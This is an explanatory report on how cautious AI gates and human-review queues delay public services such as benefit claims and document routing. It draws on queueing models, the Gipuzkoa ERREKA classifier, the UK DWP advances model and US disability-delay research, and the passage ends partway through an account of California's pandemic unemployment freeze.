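# Harms of delay when cautious AI gating slows public services

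## What an AI gate is and why blocking is not free

Public bodies increasingly use artificial intelligence to sort, approve or flag applications. They often add a gate, which is a rule that stops an automated decision from taking effect until someone has checked it. The gate is meant to catch mistakes, but it also makes people wait, and people waiting for income, medical treatment or permission to build can come to harm in the meantime.

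The Provincial Council of Gipuzkoa, in Spain's Basque Country, runs a simple gate of this kind. Each year its registry receives more than 1.6 million citizen requests, letters from other administrations and technical documents. According to Kum's article *Spanish local body turns to AI*, on the public-sector news site GovInsider, staff had to classify as many as 100,000 of these by hand. In October 2025 the council introduced ERREKA, a text classifier built with IZFE, the province's publicly owned IT company. ERREKA picks a department for each document and gives the choice a confidence level. High-confidence documents go straight to the department. Medium-confidence documents go to a staff member, who can approve the suggestion with one click. Staff handle low-confidence documents manually, as before.

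The council and IZFE report that ERREKA classifies nearly 80 percent of entries automatically, with an overall accuracy of 93.4 percent. Under the manual system, about 8 percent of cases involved errors and reassignments, so the two error rates look broadly similar, though they may not measure the same thing. The manual work took 8,300 hours a year, or about five minutes per entry. If the remaining fifth of entries took five minutes each, one full-time employee could handle them, compared with five under the manual system, but these entries are probably harder than average. Kum gives no waiting times, so it is unclear whether they now move faster or slower.

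A delay at ERREKA is usually mild because the system decides which department reads a document, not who gets a benefit. Delays could do more harm in other services in the same province. According to *Asistente IA para la Valoración de la Dependencia* (Carrasco, 2024), a presentation from IZFE, 3,184 people in Gipuzkoa were waiting for care-dependency assessments at the end of 2022, and a case took 112 days to resolve. That backlog existed before any AI was used, and IZFE presented it as a reason to build an AI assistant for the assessors. If such a service adopted a gate like ERREKA's, a low confidence score could send a frail person's file to the back of a queue that is already months long.

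### The four outcomes of a gate

Every gate has a threshold, the level of confidence or risk at which it lets a case through or holds it. ERREKA has two, one between high and medium confidence and one between medium and low. Sending a held case to a human reviewer is called a referral. The referral rate is the share of cases referred, a little over a fifth at ERREKA. Held cases waiting for a reviewer form the review queue.

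A gate can wrongly let a case through, which is a false release, or wrongly hold one, which is a false block.

| | The case should go through | The case should be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **The gate lets it through** | Correct release: a sound decision takes effect at once | False release: a wrong decision takes effect |
| **The gate holds it** | False block: a sound decision waits for a reviewer | Correct hold: a reviewer gets the chance to fix a wrong decision |

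Suppose an AI system is about to approve 1,000 applications, and 50 of the approvals are wrong. The gate holds 200 cases, including 40 of the wrong ones. That leaves 10 false releases and 160 false blocks, so four out of five people in the review queue are waiting even though their approvals were correct. If the agency makes the gate stricter, so that it holds 400 cases and catches 48 of the 50 errors, it prevents 8 more false releases but adds 192 false blocks, or 24 extra people waiting for each extra error caught. A gate that holds many sound cases in order to let few wrong ones through is a conservative gate. Whether 24 to 1 is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong approval does compared with a wait, and any formula for the threshold has to weigh the two.

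A false block differs from a wrongful refusal because the applicant may eventually get everything they asked for, and the harm comes from the wait. The holding cost is the harm that one more day of waiting does to the applicant and to others affected. It also applies to cases the gate correctly held, because some of those applicants qualify for part of what they claimed or made an innocent mistake on the form.

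The table also rests on the assumption that reviewers decide held cases correctly. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which proposes a way to test software that reads financial documents, instead distinguishes four outcomes of a review: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts one, needlessly changes a correct output, or passes an unresolved case to someone else. Changing a correct output adds a wrong decision to the delay, and passing the case on adds a second wait. An agency that records only whether a human looked at the file cannot tell these outcomes apart.

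### Why false blocks are hard to see

When a benefits office pays someone who was not entitled to the money, it has a record of the amount, date and account number, so an auditor can find the payment years later. A false block is harder to detect. If a reviewer opens the file after five weeks, finds nothing wrong and approves it, the record looks the same as one for an application delayed by a busy month. The applicant may never learn that a confidence score caused the delay. If they give up before the review, the office closes the file as withdrawn and nobody finds out whether the claim was valid.

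Reporting rules make the difference larger. The US federal government requires states to report how much they pay to ineligible people, whether through fraud or honest mistakes. Herd and Moynihan (2020) point out in *Administrative burdens in the time of Covid-19* that it does not require systematic reports on eligible people who get nothing. They put the overpayment rate in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, at 5 to 6 percent, and the share of eligible people who go without SNAP at about 20 percent. Many of those people never applied, so the 20 percent is not a count of false blocks, but it does show roughly how large a group the compulsory statistics leave out.

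Officials also have their own reasons to worry more about false releases. The introduction to *Administrative Burdens and Inequality in Policy Implementation* (2023), by Pamela Herd, Hilary Hoynes, Jamila Michener and Donald Moynihan, describes this as blame avoidance, since bureaucrats face more punishment for failures than reward for good results and may never hear about the trouble their rules cause. It cites a study of pandemic rental assistance in which administrators underestimated how burdensome their programmes were but paid close attention to fraud and the possibility of a federal audit. That finding did not involve AI, but an official choosing a threshold for an AI gate would face the same incentives.

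Some false releases also stay hidden, because a successful fraud is invisible until someone looks for it. Agencies already have to look for improper payments, but counting false blocks would require someone to follow up the cases the gate held.

There is little evidence about government AI. *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, a GovInsider commentary by the AI specialist Roney Lima do Nascimento, cites OECD figures from 2026 showing that 35 of 36 OECD countries use AI somewhere in government, but only 10 report measuring its impact and only eight have a feedback or complaint mechanism for it. Do Nascimento uses ERREKA to argue that human review can split a service into a fast lane for routine files and a slow lane for unusual ones. A system could speed up 80 percent of cases, slow down the other 20 percent, and still improve its average. The slow lane might fill up with people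 who have variable incomes, unusual addresses or complicated households, because their files look least like the ones the model learned from. This worry about the design is plausible, but do Nascimento has no data showing that ERREKA has slowed anyone down.

### A gate on the AI, and AI as a gate on people

The phrase "AI gate" could describe two arrangements. The first is a gate on the AI, where the system would approve an application but a person has to confirm the approval before it counts. The second is a gate on people, where a claim would normally go ahead but the agency holds it because a model flagged it as suspicious. The applicant may get the same "under review" message either way. The difference shows in what would happen if the agency switched the AI off. Staff would have to process every case themselves if the gate was on the AI, while the flagged claims would proceed with the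 rest if the gate was on people.

ERREKA has a gate on the AI, as does Avola, a Dutch tool that advises caseworkers on benefit eligibility. According to its public register entry, Avola makes no decisions automatically and the caseworker has the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical failure in which Avola makes a wrong recommendation based on out-of-date data about a citizen, the caseworker trusts the tool too much and approves it, and the citizen loses a benefit they are eligible for.

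In the table's terms this is a false release, even though the applicant suffers, because the gate released a refusal that it should have held. Holding an automated refusal tends to protect the applicant, at least if payments continue in the meantime. Most of the harm from delay is likely to come from holding automated approvals, which keeps money or treatment from people the system has already judged eligible.

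*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on AI in US public benefits, describes several forms of human oversight. Reviewers may keep or change a finished AI output, caseworkers may use the output as one tool in their own decision, or people may supply information to an AI that then decides. Only the first is a gate in the strict sense, because it is the only one in which a finished automated decision waits for a person. The report also lists harms from algorithmic systems in benefits, including ruined credit, lost independence, worsened health and preventable deaths. These harms are mostly reasons to put a gate on the AI, so it would be misleading to cite them as evidence that such a gate is too slow.

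Findings about the harm of a day's wait carry over best between the two arrangements. A tenant who cannot pay the rent is in much the same trouble whether a model flagged the file as uncertain, a model flagged it as possible fraud, or the office had no model and was slow, so research on services without AI is relevant. IZA's *Waiting for welfare* summarises a study of Dutch welfare applications in which longer processing reduced take-up and also lowered re-employment among the people who were eventually awarded benefits. The match is still imperfect, because a fraud investigation causes a fear that an ordinary queue does not, and cutting off a payment that someone lives on is different from being late with the first one.

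Error rates for fraud models do not apply to eligibility models. If most of the claims a fraud model flags turn out to be sound, that reflects how well the model detects fraud. An eligibility model's uncertain approvals involve different people and a different kind of doubt, so the share that are correct could be much higher or much lower. Evidence about reviewers applies in part. People can defer too readily to a machine in both arrangements, but confirming a proposed payment and clearing someone of suspicion are different jobs, with different consequences for a reviewer who makes a mistake. A good record at sorting documents, such as ERREKA's, is very weak evidence that an agency can safely let a model freeze payments.

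### Waiting as an administrative burden

The public administration concept of administrative burden covers much of what happens to people whom a gate blocks or delays. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) defines it as the experience of policy implementation as onerous. It has three parts. Learning costs come from finding out that a service exists and what it requires. Compliance costs are the time and effort spent on paperwork, documents and other bureaucratic demands. Psychological costs are the emotional effects of dealing with the state, such as stress, stigma and loss of autonomy. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) applies the same three categories to benefits systems that use large language models.

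Waiting is mainly a compliance cost. *Administrative Burdens and Inequality in Policy Implementation* classes time on hold and on wait lists this way, and cites research by Jennifer Bouek on childcare wait lists that could last for years. Families had to keep taking action to hold their places, and many lost them because they could not keep up. Equitable Growth (2024), a US research organisation, counts the stress of not knowing how long a benefit will take as a psychological cost, and notes that federal agencies have been slow to report such burdens. An AI gate can add a learning cost, because the applicant has to find out why the case has stalled and which document might get it moving. The holding cost is broader than these three costs because it also includes the unpaid rent or untreated illness that results from the wait.

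A check can go badly wrong without any AI. Arkansas began requiring people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, to report their work. More than 18,000 people lost coverage, and one study estimated that 95 percent of them were still eligible. Losing insurance is worse than a delay, but in the terms of the table, nearly all of these losses were false blocks by that estimate.

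Some economists have defended friction of this kind as an "ordeal mechanism". They argue that people who do not much need a benefit will drop out rather than spend the time, so the money will go to those who do. Herd and her co-authors reply that getting through a bureaucratic process takes education, health, free time and a working phone, which the neediest people are least likely to have. They cite a US study in which Social Security office closures tended to reduce access for people with lower incomes, less education and more severe disabilities. Delay seems an especially poor way to identify who needs help, because people with savings can wait longer than people without.

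Some checks can still be justified. Herd and Moynihan accept that a government may impose some burdens on applicants, for instance to make sure that a programme for the poor serves only the poor. They object to burdens that are too heavy for their purpose, such as new anti-fraud measures in a programme with hardly any fraud. An AI gate can be judged by the same standard, by asking when holding a case does more harm than it prevents. The answer will differ between a misfiled letter about a road and an application for home care. It can also change from month to month in the same office, because each new referral may lengthen the wait for everyone behind it.

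## How referrals turn into waiting

A gate's threshold determines how many cases reach the review queue, and the wait depends on how that number compares with what the reviewers can handle. A few more referrals make little difference when reviewers have time to spare, but can multiply the wait when they are almost fully occupied.

### A small office

Suppose a benefits office gets 100 applications a week and has one reviewer, who can finish 10 cases a week on average. If the gate refers 8 percent of applications, 8 cases a week reach the reviewer. The standard formula for a queue of this kind is:

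average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 8 arrivals a week, the average time from referral to the reviewer's decision is 1/(10 − 8), or half a week. If the office makes the gate slightly stricter, so that it refers 9.5 percent of applications, the reviewer receives three more cases a fortnight and the average time quadruples to 1/(10 − 9.5), or two weeks.

| Cases referred per week | Average time | Average number of open cases | The slowest tenth take at least |
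|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 | 1.2 weeks |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 | 2.3 weeks |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 | 4.6 weeks |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 | 23 weeks |

The wait grows this quickly because a reviewer cannot use a quiet week's idle time in a busy one. With 8 arrivals a week, the reviewer can handle two extra cases a week, so a surge of ten cases takes about five weeks to clear. With 9.5 arrivals, the reviewer can handle only half an extra case a week, so the same surge takes about 20 weeks, and another will often come before then.

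Queueing theorists call this model an M/M/1 queue. A single reviewer takes cases in the order they arrive, and nobody withdraws. Cases arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so many reviews are short and a few are very long. The formula gives a long-run average, which the queue could take more than a year to build up to at 9.5 arrivals a week. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) makes the same assumptions about arrivals and review times in a model of an AI system backed by a team of human experts.

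Real offices will depart from these assumptions, sometimes in ways that shorten waits and sometimes in ways that lengthen them. If every review took the same time, the average wait with 9.5 arrivals would be about one week instead of two. If applications came in bunches, for instance after a factory closed, the wait would be longer. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting when waits start to climb than for predicting how long a particular applicant will wait.

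### When reviewers cannot keep up

The formula stops working once arrivals reach capacity, because the queue then never settles at an average length. When an agency is overloaded, its backlog grows each day by the number of arrivals minus the number of cases staff can review. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 cases a day and its staff can review 125. If the gate refers 10 percent, staff can keep up with the 100 referrals a day. If it refers 15 percent, 150 cases a day go to review, 25 more than staff can handle. After 250 working days, or about a year, 6,250 cases are waiting. At 125 reviews a day, a new case then waits 50 working days.

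After four working weeks, the backlog is 500 cases and the wait is only four days, which might look like an ordinary busy month. Even if the agency returns to a 10 percent referral rate at the end of the year, it has spare capacity for only 25 cases a day and needs another 250 working days to clear the backlog that has built up by then. Over the two years, the gate refers 62,500 cases, which wait 25 working days on average.

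This calculation assumes that the same number of cases arrives every day, that reviewers work through them in order at a constant speed, and that nobody withdraws. A real agency would probably bring in overtime or change the threshold within a year. But a long queue also creates more work, because people phone to ask what has happened and their documents go out of date.

The referral rate can rise even if nobody decides to be more cautious. A new application form or a change in the law could produce more cases unlike those the model was trained on, so more fall below the same confidence threshold. Wang and Rachev study a related problem, "reliability drift", in which a given risk score starts to mean a higher chance of error than before. The natural response is to refer more cases, but the reviewers have no more hours to handle them. Wang and Rachev prove that when arrivals and drift are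 together high enough, no policy can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing indefinitely. Retraining the model may fix the drift, but they note that it can take weeks.

A hold can also slow a service without an AI referral or an overloaded reviewer. In April 2025, the US Social Security Administration began a three-day hold on all benefit claims made by phone, to check them for fraud. *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reported that this slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25 percent. The agency found two probable frauds among more than 110,000 claims, and Government Executive (2025) reported that the checks flagged less than 1 percent of claims as potentially fraudulent. If every claim waited the full three days, that is about 165,000 days of waiting for each probable fraud. The checks may also have deterred some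 fraud, which these figures don't measure, but the agency dropped the blanket hold in May.

### Why busy reviewers should get fewer cases

If each referral lengthens the queue, the right number of referrals depends on how long the queue already is. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) cites as closely related earlier work Lykouris and Weng's model of human review under congestion. The model's main example is content moderation, where an AI system screens social media posts and people check some of them.

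In Lykouris and Weng's model, the system classifies each new post by leaving it up or taking it down, and decides whether to admit it to human review. Whenever a reviewer is free, the system picks which waiting post comes next. The classification stands unless a reviewer overturns it.

The expected loss from leaving a post unreviewed depends on how likely the classification is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake does per day, and how many days the post will stay in circulation. Review can prevent only the harm that would come after it. If a post waits behind 50 others, much of the harm may be done by the time a reviewer sees it, and in the meantime it holds up the posts behind it. The system therefore admits a post for review only if its expected loss, multiplied by a constant, is at least as large as the number of similar posts already waiting. Almost any doubtful post qualifies when the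 queue is empty, but as the queue grows, a post needs a higher expected loss to qualify.

Suppose one post arrives every minute and reviewers can check one every two minutes. If the system sends nothing to review, every mistake stands. If it sends everything, the queue grows by 30 posts an hour until the reviewers are checking posts that nobody reads any more. Sending about half the posts is better than either extreme, because reviewers can then check them quickly.

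In a 1969 *Econometrica* paper, Naor studied a queue in which each customer served brings a fixed reward and each unit of waiting time has a cost. As *Learning-Based Optimal Admission Control in a Single-Server Queuing System* recounts, Naor showed that the best policy is to admit customers only while the queue is below a fixed length. Saketos and colleagues get a similar result for a language model that passes uncertain questions to experts. As the backlog grows, the model can send answers without review at a lower level of accuracy. In a test on medical questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when the experts finished each question before the next one arrived, but it greatly reduced the combined penalty for errors and delay when they could not keep up.

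None of these results comes from a public service, and waiting is more harmful for benefit applicants than for social media posts. A post waiting for review stays up or down according to the AI's classification, so the wait does harm only if the classification is wrong. An applicant whose approval is on hold usually gets nothing, even if the approval is correct. This strengthens the argument for referring fewer cases when reviewers are busy. The models are also built on the assumption that reviewers are always right, which makes review look more valuable than it is.

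One argument against relaxing the gate on busy days is that two people with identical applications may get different treatment because one applied in January and the other in June. Someone planning a fraud could also wait for a busy period.

### Who ends up in the queue

Do Nascimento predicts in GovInsider that unusual files will fill the slow lane, and ordinary paperwork shows why they might. Someone with a monthly salary can send in nearly identical payslips, but someone who combines cleaning shifts with delivery work has a different income every month, from several payers, and the documents may not agree. Do Nascimento also mentions requests in an unfamiliar language variety. For example, a local official may have no trouble reading a tenancy agreement in a minority language that a model trained on few similar documents can't interpret reliably.

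Lykouris and Weng's model suggests that the disadvantage could also last. An AI system that learns from its reviewers gets better at the kinds of cases they review. In one of their examples, a platform receives text posts and a smaller number of videos, and reviewers always take the next case from the longer line. The text line is always longer, so reviewers very likely never see a video. The system never learns that 95 percent of the videos are harmful and leaves them all up. A benefits agency could make a similar mistake if its reviewers concentrated on the most common problem and left unusual files until later.

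The best data on unequal referral come from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which uses a machine-learning model to screen new claimants who request advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The model checks for possible fraud and refers high-risk requests to an official. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model referred different groups in the year to March 2025, and how often officials then refused the advance.

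| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral ended in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

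The model was more than twice as likely to refer non-UK nationals, but officials refused about the same share of referrals in both groups. Non-UK nationals with sound requests were therefore more than twice as likely to have them held, though on one view this is fair because a referral was equally likely to be justified in either group. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is harder to defend. The model referred them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were justified much less often. People who reported an illness might also have complicated claims, but the model was much less likely to refer them.

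DWP concluded that discrimination was a minimal concern, but said it would retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. IMA (2026), a UK body that monitors the rights of EU citizens, looked into whether the model used nationality as a risk factor. Confidential information from DWP satisfied the IMA that the model did not. Other features of a claim could be more common among non-UK nationals, which might explain the difference in referrals.

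The delay was short for most people. Advances that the model flagged and an official then approved arrived a median of one day after the request, while the median for advances that no fraud control had flagged was the same day. DWP published only medians, though, and a median would be the same whether the slowest tenth waited three days or three months. It also published nothing on language or variable income, so the data cannot confirm do Nascimento's prediction about who waits longest.

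### How the average can hide the slowest cases

In a hypothetical office, 90 out of every 100 applicants wait 10 days for a decision and the other 10, whose files are more complicated, wait 30 days. The average wait is 12 days. The office then introduces an AI system that approves the 90 simple applications on the same day and refers the other 10. It also moves some of its staff elsewhere, so the referred cases now take 60 days. The average wait falls from 12 days to 6 and the median from 10 days to zero, but the applicants with complicated files wait twice as long.

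If the office instead kept all its staff and put them on the 10 difficult files, those applicants would probably get their decisions sooner than they used to. Similarly, the effect of ERREKA, the document classifier in Gipuzkoa, on slow cases depends largely on what happens to the thousands of hours that staff no longer spend sorting. An agency that introduces AI mainly to save on salaries is more likely to delay its slowest cases further.

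No agency or researcher appears to have published waiting times for the tenth of applicants who wait longest, before and after an AI gate was introduced. The claims that these gates leave some people waiting longer and that they free staff to help with difficult cases are therefore both predictions from arithmetic. Testing either claim would require an agency to record how long its slowest cases take as well as its typical ones.

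### Can AI speed up the reviewers?

Faster reviewers would shorten waits considerably. In the small office with 9.5 referrals a week, raising the reviewer's capacity from 10 cases a week to 11 would cut the average time a referral takes from two weeks to about five days. In the overloaded agency, reviewers would need to work 20 percent faster just to stop the queue from growing. Hiring more people is slow when the work is complicated. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Californian unemployment insurance adjudicator who was still called "the new guy" after 17 years in the job.

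Magesh and colleagues ran a randomized trial of an AI assistant with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, whose adjudicators decide whether people who have lost or left a job qualify for unemployment insurance. If the worker and the employer give different accounts, the adjudicator sends them follow-up questions, and the exchange can take weeks. The assistant suggested topics to ask about and then drafted the questions, which the adjudicator could edit. It was not a gate, because it helped adjudicators make their own decisions, but adjudicating claims is the sort of work that fills a review queue.

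Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each worked on about ten claims a week, alternating weeks with and without the assistant. The researchers assigned each claim to four adjudicators, two with the assistant and two without, and collected 788 drafts. Six staff from the department's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

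The assistant saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.8). It seems to have sped up some claims that were already quick. On complicated claims, adjudicators spent the time saved on editing the draft. The assistant also made the questionnaires slightly longer, averaging 4.3 questions instead of 3.8, so people had slightly more to answer. The reviewers saw no clear difference in quality between drafts written with and without it (p = 0.37).

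A study that compared the AI's drafts only with past practice could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers also compared drafts written by the AI alone with the questions adjudicators had sent when the claims were first decided. Reviewers preferred the AI's draft in 54 percent of these comparisons and the original in 31 percent, although there were only 90 comparisons and the result was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.1). An agency that saw only this result might have bought the system. But the drafts adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial also beat the originals, by 56 percent to 26 percent, so most of the apparent improvement over past practice need not have come from the AI.

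Magesh and colleagues give three possible explanations for why the unaided drafts were so much better than the originals. The adjudicators in the trial may have been more skilled than average, since the department did not choose them at random. They also had no backlog, and the trial software put all the relevant information in one place. Finally, they may have taken more care because they knew they were being studied. The trial cannot separate these explanations, but if the lack of a backlog and the software made the difference, then a lighter workload and better software could provide some of the benefit people hope to get from AI.

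All eight adjudicators called the assistant useful, though only half thought it saved them time. Two said it often helped them find topics they would otherwise have missed, and the reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with its help. Their unassisted drafts were worse than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the assistant. Two people are too few to show that AI helps weaker or newer staff in general, but the idea is worth testing during a hiring surge, when an agency has many inexperienced reviewers and a growing queue.

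The trial is also limited evidence of what a better system could do. The assistant used a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model that the researchers could run on the department's secure computers, and was far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The trial also measured only the time it took to draft questions. Much of an unemployment claim's delay comes from waiting for the worker and the employer to reply, so a questionnaire that took just as long to write but avoided a second round of questions could still save weeks. Magesh and colleagues suggest using the model when people first apply, to point out missing information before the claim reaches an adjudicator. They have not tested this, but if it worked, some claims would never need to join the queue.

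## What waiting for benefits costs

The strongest evidence on how delay affects people comes from US Social Security Disability Insurance, a programme in which human examiners decided claims without AI. It pays people who have worked but no longer can because of a long-term illness or injury. While they wait, applicants must stay below an earnings limit, about $1,000 a month in the 2000s, because earning more would count as proof that they can work. Many therefore stay out of work until the agency decides.

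### Fast and slow examiners

Comparing people who waited a long time with those who waited a short time would understate the harm of long waits. Examiners can often approve the most severe cases quickly, and those applicants are the least likely to work again however long they wait.

Autor, Maestas and colleagues (2015), in *Does Delay Cause Decay?*, avoided this problem by using differences in how quickly examiners worked. They studied just over a million people who got an initial decision in 2005 and followed their earnings in tax records until 2011. Each state office assigned applicants to examiners more or less at random, apart from some sorting by type of impairment and terminal illness. An examiner near the slow end took an average of 1.9 months longer per case than one near the fast end, and differences in their cases explained less than half of the variation between examiners.

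The researchers predicted each applicant's wait from the average time the examiner spent on everyone else's case, which the applicant's own health could not influence. They also checked whether slow examiners approved more or fewer claims, since that would have mixed up the effect of waiting with the effect of getting the benefit. Examiners' speed and approval rates were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.016.

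An extra 2.1 months of waiting reduced the long-run share of applicants earning more than the programme's limit, roughly $12,000 a year, by 0.36 percentage points, or 3.5 percent. It also reduced applicants' average annual earnings by $178, or 5.1 percent.

The average loss was small partly because most applicants would not have worked much anyway. Only 24 percent earned more than $1,000 in the third year after the decision. Delay had little effect on the quarter of applicants with the lowest past earnings, so the losses probably fell mainly on people who could realistically have gone back to work.

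Each extra month of waiting reduced the share of applicants with earnings of at least $1,000 by 0.47 percentage points in the third year. By the sixth year the effect had fallen by about half and could have been due to chance, and the long-run result for substantial work was only marginally significant. But among people approved at the first decision, each extra month reduced employment by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, and the effect lasted all six years. These people most closely match a false block, because their claims were sound and only the speed of approval differed.

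Autor and colleagues also estimate that the average total wait of 14.1 months, including appeals, lowered applicants' earnings in the third year by 46 percent. This estimate is much less certain because it extrapolates from the effect of a few weeks to a wait of more than a year. Examiners in the same office typically differed by only a few weeks in how long they took, after adjusting for the mix of cases.

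### Why early delay did no damage

Disability insurance has a five-month waiting period, which starts when the disability does. Benefits cannot begin until the waiting period ends, and applicants must not do substantial work during it, even if they have already been approved. Afterwards, approved applicants get a nine-month trial period in which they can work without losing their benefits.

Suppose two people stop work on 1 January and immediately apply for benefits. One is approved in March and the other in May, but neither can try returning to substantial work until June, so the extra two months make no difference to their careers. If the approvals came in July and September instead, the second person would have to stay out of work two months longer.

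About a quarter of the people approved at the first decision got their answer during the waiting period, and for them a slower examiner had no detectable effect on later employment. After the waiting period, each extra month of delay reduced employment two years later by 0.53 points. If slow examiners had harmed applicants in other ways, such as by losing their documents, employment should have fallen in the early group too. The harm therefore seems to come from enforced time out of work. People's skills may fade, they may lose interest in working, or employers may be wary of a long gap, but the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

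In September 2026, Senator Andy Kim introduced a bill to phase out the waiting period over five years (Bramwell, 2026, *Bill Would Cut Wait Times for Social Security Disability, Medicare Payments*). If it became law, even the first months of processing would probably start to affect people's careers, because a quick approval could let them try working sooner.

The size of the effect does not carry over directly to other benefits, so an agency that runs an AI gate for housing support, for example, could not estimate the effect by multiplying its delays by 0.47. People claiming unemployment insurance are supposed to look for work while they wait, and a parent waiting for food assistance may already have a job. But the damage may not be limited to disability insurance, since the Dutch welfare study that IZA summarised also found less re-employment after longer processing.

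### How long people wait now

In the late 2010s, an initial disability decision took 110 to 120 days, according to AARP, the US organisation for older people. The wait had roughly doubled by 2024 and has since partly fallen back. The Social Security Administration gave the following figures in a 2026 letter to Senator Collins. Each row covers October to April, the first seven months of the US government's financial year.

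| Fiscal year | Initial decision | Hearing decision | Initial claims pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 229.5 days | 357 days | 1,246,050 |
| 2025 | 231.8 days | 285 days | 999,583 |
| 2026 | 194.7 days | 266 days | 852,875 |

The full-year results are similar. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), a news report from October, said the average wait for an initial decision was 40 days, or 17 percent, shorter than in fiscal 2024, which implies a wait of about 195 days. The agency credited a "digital-first strategy" for its improvements.

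An initial decision still takes about 80 days longer than in the late 2010s, which is more than the 2.1 months in the study by Autor and colleagues. The backlog also seems to be growing again. It was 911,000 claims in the October report, up from about 853,000 in April and slightly above the 885,000 in the Social Security Administration's *Workload and Outcome Measures FY 2025 Actuals*. A growing backlog takes time to affect the average wait, because the average includes only claims the agency has finished.

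People who appeal wait much longer. A second look at a refused claim, called a reconsideration, averaged 241 days in fiscal 2025. At these speeds, someone who is refused twice and then wins at a hearing spends about 700 days waiting for decisions, plus the time to file each appeal. AARP describes an applicant named Jose who had eight surgeries and could not work. The agency turned Jose down twice before approving the claim in 2021, after five years. Jose had to go on public assistance in the meantime.

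### Deaths and bankruptcies during the wait

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted how many people died or went bankrupt while appealing a refusal of disability benefits. Its report *Social Security Disability* (2020) found that 109,725 people died before getting a final decision on appeals they had filed in fiscal years 2008 to 2019, about 1.2 percent of some 9 million appeals.

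Martin O'Malley, then head of the Social Security Administration, told Congress that about 30,000 people had died in 2023 with a disability claim pending (O'Malley, 2024, *Testimony by Martin O'Malley*). GAO counted 11,181 such deaths in 2018, but only among people who were appealing. The 2023 figure also includes people waiting for their first decision, so the two figures do not show that deaths nearly tripled.

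Neither figure measures how many people died because of the wait. Suppose 1 percent of applicants die each year however quickly the agency works. If a million people are waiting at any time, about 10,000 will die waiting each year. If the wait doubles, about two million will be waiting and the count will rise to about 20,000, even though the same people die on the same dates.

Comparing death rates does not show how much harm waiting causes, because the groups being compared differ in health. GAO cites an analysis by Social Security Administration actuaries, who found that people waiting for a hearing died at about 2.5 times the rate of the general population, after adjusting for age and sex. But in 2017 their death rate was 0.92 percent, compared with 3.56 percent among people approved for benefits within the previous two years. The approved group had the higher rate because examiners approve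 many of the sickest people early, and those still waiting for a hearing tend to be less ill.

Delay could plausibly lead to deaths by leaving people without money for food, heating or medicine, but these sources do not show how often this happens. The study by Autor and colleagues cannot be used to measure it, because it excluded about 108,000 applicants who died within two years of their initial decision.

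GAO also found that about 48,000 people filed for bankruptcy during an appeal in fiscal years 2014 to 2019, or 1.3 percent of those who appealed. Another 45,000 filed before they claimed disability benefits, and 90,000 filed after their final decision. Illness and lost wages can bankrupt people at any of these stages, and the stages differ in length, so the totals cannot show whether waiting raised the risk. GAO did not examine whether the appeals contributed to the bankruptcies.

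About 21,000 people, or 44.6 percent of those who went bankrupt during an appeal, later won their benefits. Earlier payments might have prevented some of these bankruptcies, although others could have come from debts that the benefits would never have covered.

Evidence on hunger and eviction is weaker still. O'Malley testified that "countless individuals" who received overdue payments had reported that the money let them avoid eviction or buy medical supplies. The payments came from Supplemental Security Income, a programme for people with low incomes who are disabled or old. These reports make it plausible that late payments lead to evictions, but they don't show how many. They also come only from people whose money arrived in time to help.

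### California's unemployment freeze

In California, a gate stopped payments to hundreds of thousands of people at once. As the state's unemployment rate rose from 4.3 percent in February 2020 to 16.2 percent in April, its Employment Development Department received a surge of claims. Criminals also filed claims, often in other people's names. The California State Auditor (2021) reported that the department had paid over $10 billion on claims it later decided might be fraudulent.

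Some of the failures were basic. More than 1,700 claims came from a single address. The department paid roughly $810 million to 45,000 people in jail or prison because it did not check all new claims against prison records. It also paid $1 billion to people whose identities it doubted, before discovering that it had accidentally removed a safeguard for four months.

At the same time, honest claimants were waiting too long. *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan advisers, gives the fullest account. Between 30 and 50 percent of applicants during the pandemic waited more than 21 days for their first payment, compared with 15 to 20 percent in normal times. The department sent about 40 percent of applications to staff to process by hand, often because of small mismatches, such as a middle initial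 on the application and a full middle name on the driving licence. In September 2020, a team appointed by the governor found that the department was sending staff more of these claims than they could handle.

The department's first large freeze covered 344,000 accounts at Bank of America, which issued its payment cards. The State Auditor found that the department had no plan for helping the legitimate claimants among them and was slow to accept responsibility.

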